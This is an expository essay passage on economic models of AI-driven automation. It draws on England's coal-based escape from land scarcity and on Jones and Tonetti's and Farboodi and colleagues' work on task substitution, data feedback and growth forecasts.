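England is a clear historical case of an economy escaping its dependence on a scarce input that had held it back for centuries. Before industrialisation, its land supplied food, wood for heating, fodder for horses and fibre for cloth. As the population grew, more people had to share the same fields, so each additional worker produced less.

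If land earns a third of all income and σ is 1, doubling the number of workers and tools raises output by only 59 per cent, and output per person falls by 21 per cent. If land's share were a tenth, the same doubling would raise output by 87 per cent, and output per person would fall by only 7 per cent. An economy can therefore grow much faster without better methods if land earns a smaller share of income.

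*When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that this explains much of the faster growth of output during the Industrial Revolution. Productivity growth rose from 2 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1800 to 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860, but that increase was too small to explain the faster growth of output on its own.

Coal was probably the main reason land mattered less. In a year, an acre of managed woodland yields very roughly as much heat as a ton of coal, and Britain was mining about 15 million tons a year by 1800. Replacing that coal with firewood would have taken around a quarter of the island's land. Steam engines then turned coal into motion, which had previously come from wind, water and animals fed from the land.

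This history partly supports the critics. An economist fitting a growth model to English data from 1250 to 1750 would have given land a large and permanent role, and would have missed the change that coal brought. Estimates of σ and automation based on data from 1950 to 2023 could mislead in the same way if AI eases the scarcity of labour as coal eased the scarcity of land.

The slow pace of the change supports Jones and Tonetti's view. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines from 1712, but Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth sped up only a century later, and then to just half a per cent a year. Britain also continued to need land, and used other countries' fields by importing cotton and later much of its food. Coal could take over heating and power because these are fairly uniform jobs, whereas people do thousands of different ones.

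Output can grow quickly for decades without making the typical worker much better off. English workers eventually shared in the gains, but only after real wages had stagnated in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation to rapid population growth.

### When work supplies the training data

Jones and Tonetti leave open whether machines will ever do every task. Farboodi and colleagues give a reason to expect it in *Data-Driven Automation*, where doing a task also produces data about it. Recordings of surgeons at work, for example, could help train a surgical robot. More data makes machines better at the task, with diminishing returns:

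machine productivity = constant × data^η

In the main simulations, η is 0.2, so a machine needs 32 times as much data to become twice as productive. Firms switch to machines when using them becomes cheaper, as in Jones and Tonetti's model.

Farboodi and colleagues prove that machines eventually take over all tasks if σ is at most 1/η. If η is 0.2, the threshold is 5, far above any estimate of σ that Jones and Tonetti cite. When tasks are complementary, the economy still needs the ones that machines have little data on, so people have to keep doing them. Their work generates the missing data, which eventually lets machines take over those tasks too.

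If tasks are very good substitutes and differ enough in how useful their data is, firms can end up concentrating on the tasks machines already do well. Data on the other tasks then stays scarce, and people keep part of the work. This exception disappears if data from each task helps with others, directly or through a chain of related tasks.

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, a low σ slows growth because the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, a low σ also ensures that machines eventually learn those tasks.

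Eventually can be a very long time. With a fixed number of machines, the share of tasks that people do ends up falling in proportion to:

time^(−η/(1−η))

At η = 0.2 the exponent is −¼, so the share of tasks people do halves each time the number of years elapsed is multiplied by sixteen. If people still did 10 per cent of tasks after 20 years, they would do 5 per cent after 320. In one simulation, machines take over about 95 per cent of tasks fairly quickly and the rest very slowly. Machines could do those remaining tasks, but people are cheaper at the going price of computing power.

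The tail ends much sooner if the economy can also build more machines. Data makes machines more productive, higher output lets the economy build more of them, and these generate more data. Output then explodes in finite time even when σ is below 1. Wages rise at first but level off, because the loss of tasks to machines eventually exactly offsets the gain from working alongside better ones.

The theory depends on machines improving without limit as data accumulates. To justify this, Farboodi and colleagues assume that productivity is the inverse of a model's prediction error, or some power of it, and they call this assumption substantial. They also drop the unavoidable error E from the Chinchilla formula, because productivity would level off if it were included. In that case, data alone would not be enough for machines to take over the remaining tasks, though they could still do so by getting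 cheaper.

New kinds of work could also keep people employed. People learn from fewer examples than machines do, so they have an advantage at a new task until data on it builds up. If new tasks appear slowly, machines may be able to learn them from data on similar older tasks, and people would lose even that advantage.

### What the forecasts disagree about

Jones and Tonetti, Farboodi and colleagues, and the critics mostly agree on how automation works. Their forecasts differ because they make different assumptions about the value of σ, how fast automation proceeds, and whether some tasks must always be done by humans.

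The feedback formula divides the automation rate by 1−σ, so a higher σ has the same effect as faster automation. Doubling the rate, for example, is equivalent to raising σ from 0.3 to 0.65. There is decent evidence that σ is below 1, but even then, machines taking over tasks several times faster than they used to would be enough for rapid growth.

At the historical rate of 1.7 per cent a year, machines would need about 41 years to take over half of the tasks that people still do. At the computer industry's rate of 4 per cent, they would need 17. Doing it in five years would require about 14 per cent a year, far above any rate in Jones and Tonetti's data. Those data end in 2023 at the latest, so they can't rule out such a rate. But rapid progress on tests doesn't show that automation will be that fast, because a task counts as automated only when firms find the machine cheaper in everyday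 use.

Jones and Tonetti suggest that a few tasks will probably need people for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or running a kindergarten. In KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks (with Ben Jones)*, a different economist, Ben Jones, argues from history that automation always creates new bottlenecks that only people can solve. History can't settle this, because no earlier machine could learn as wide a range of work as AI can. Some jobs may also stay human because customers want a person; few people would pay to watch robots play football, however well they played.

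In the very long run, whether some tasks always require humans determines whether growth becomes explosive or is only 0.5 per cent a year. Over the next twenty years, the speed of automation matters more, and evidence on it should arrive fairly soon. Economic growth would be a better sign of that speed than labour's share of income, which stays nearly constant in Jones and Tonetti's central case while growth accelerates. In their fast simulation, income per person is growing by more than 6 per cent a year by 2030, about three times the American average of the past 150 years.
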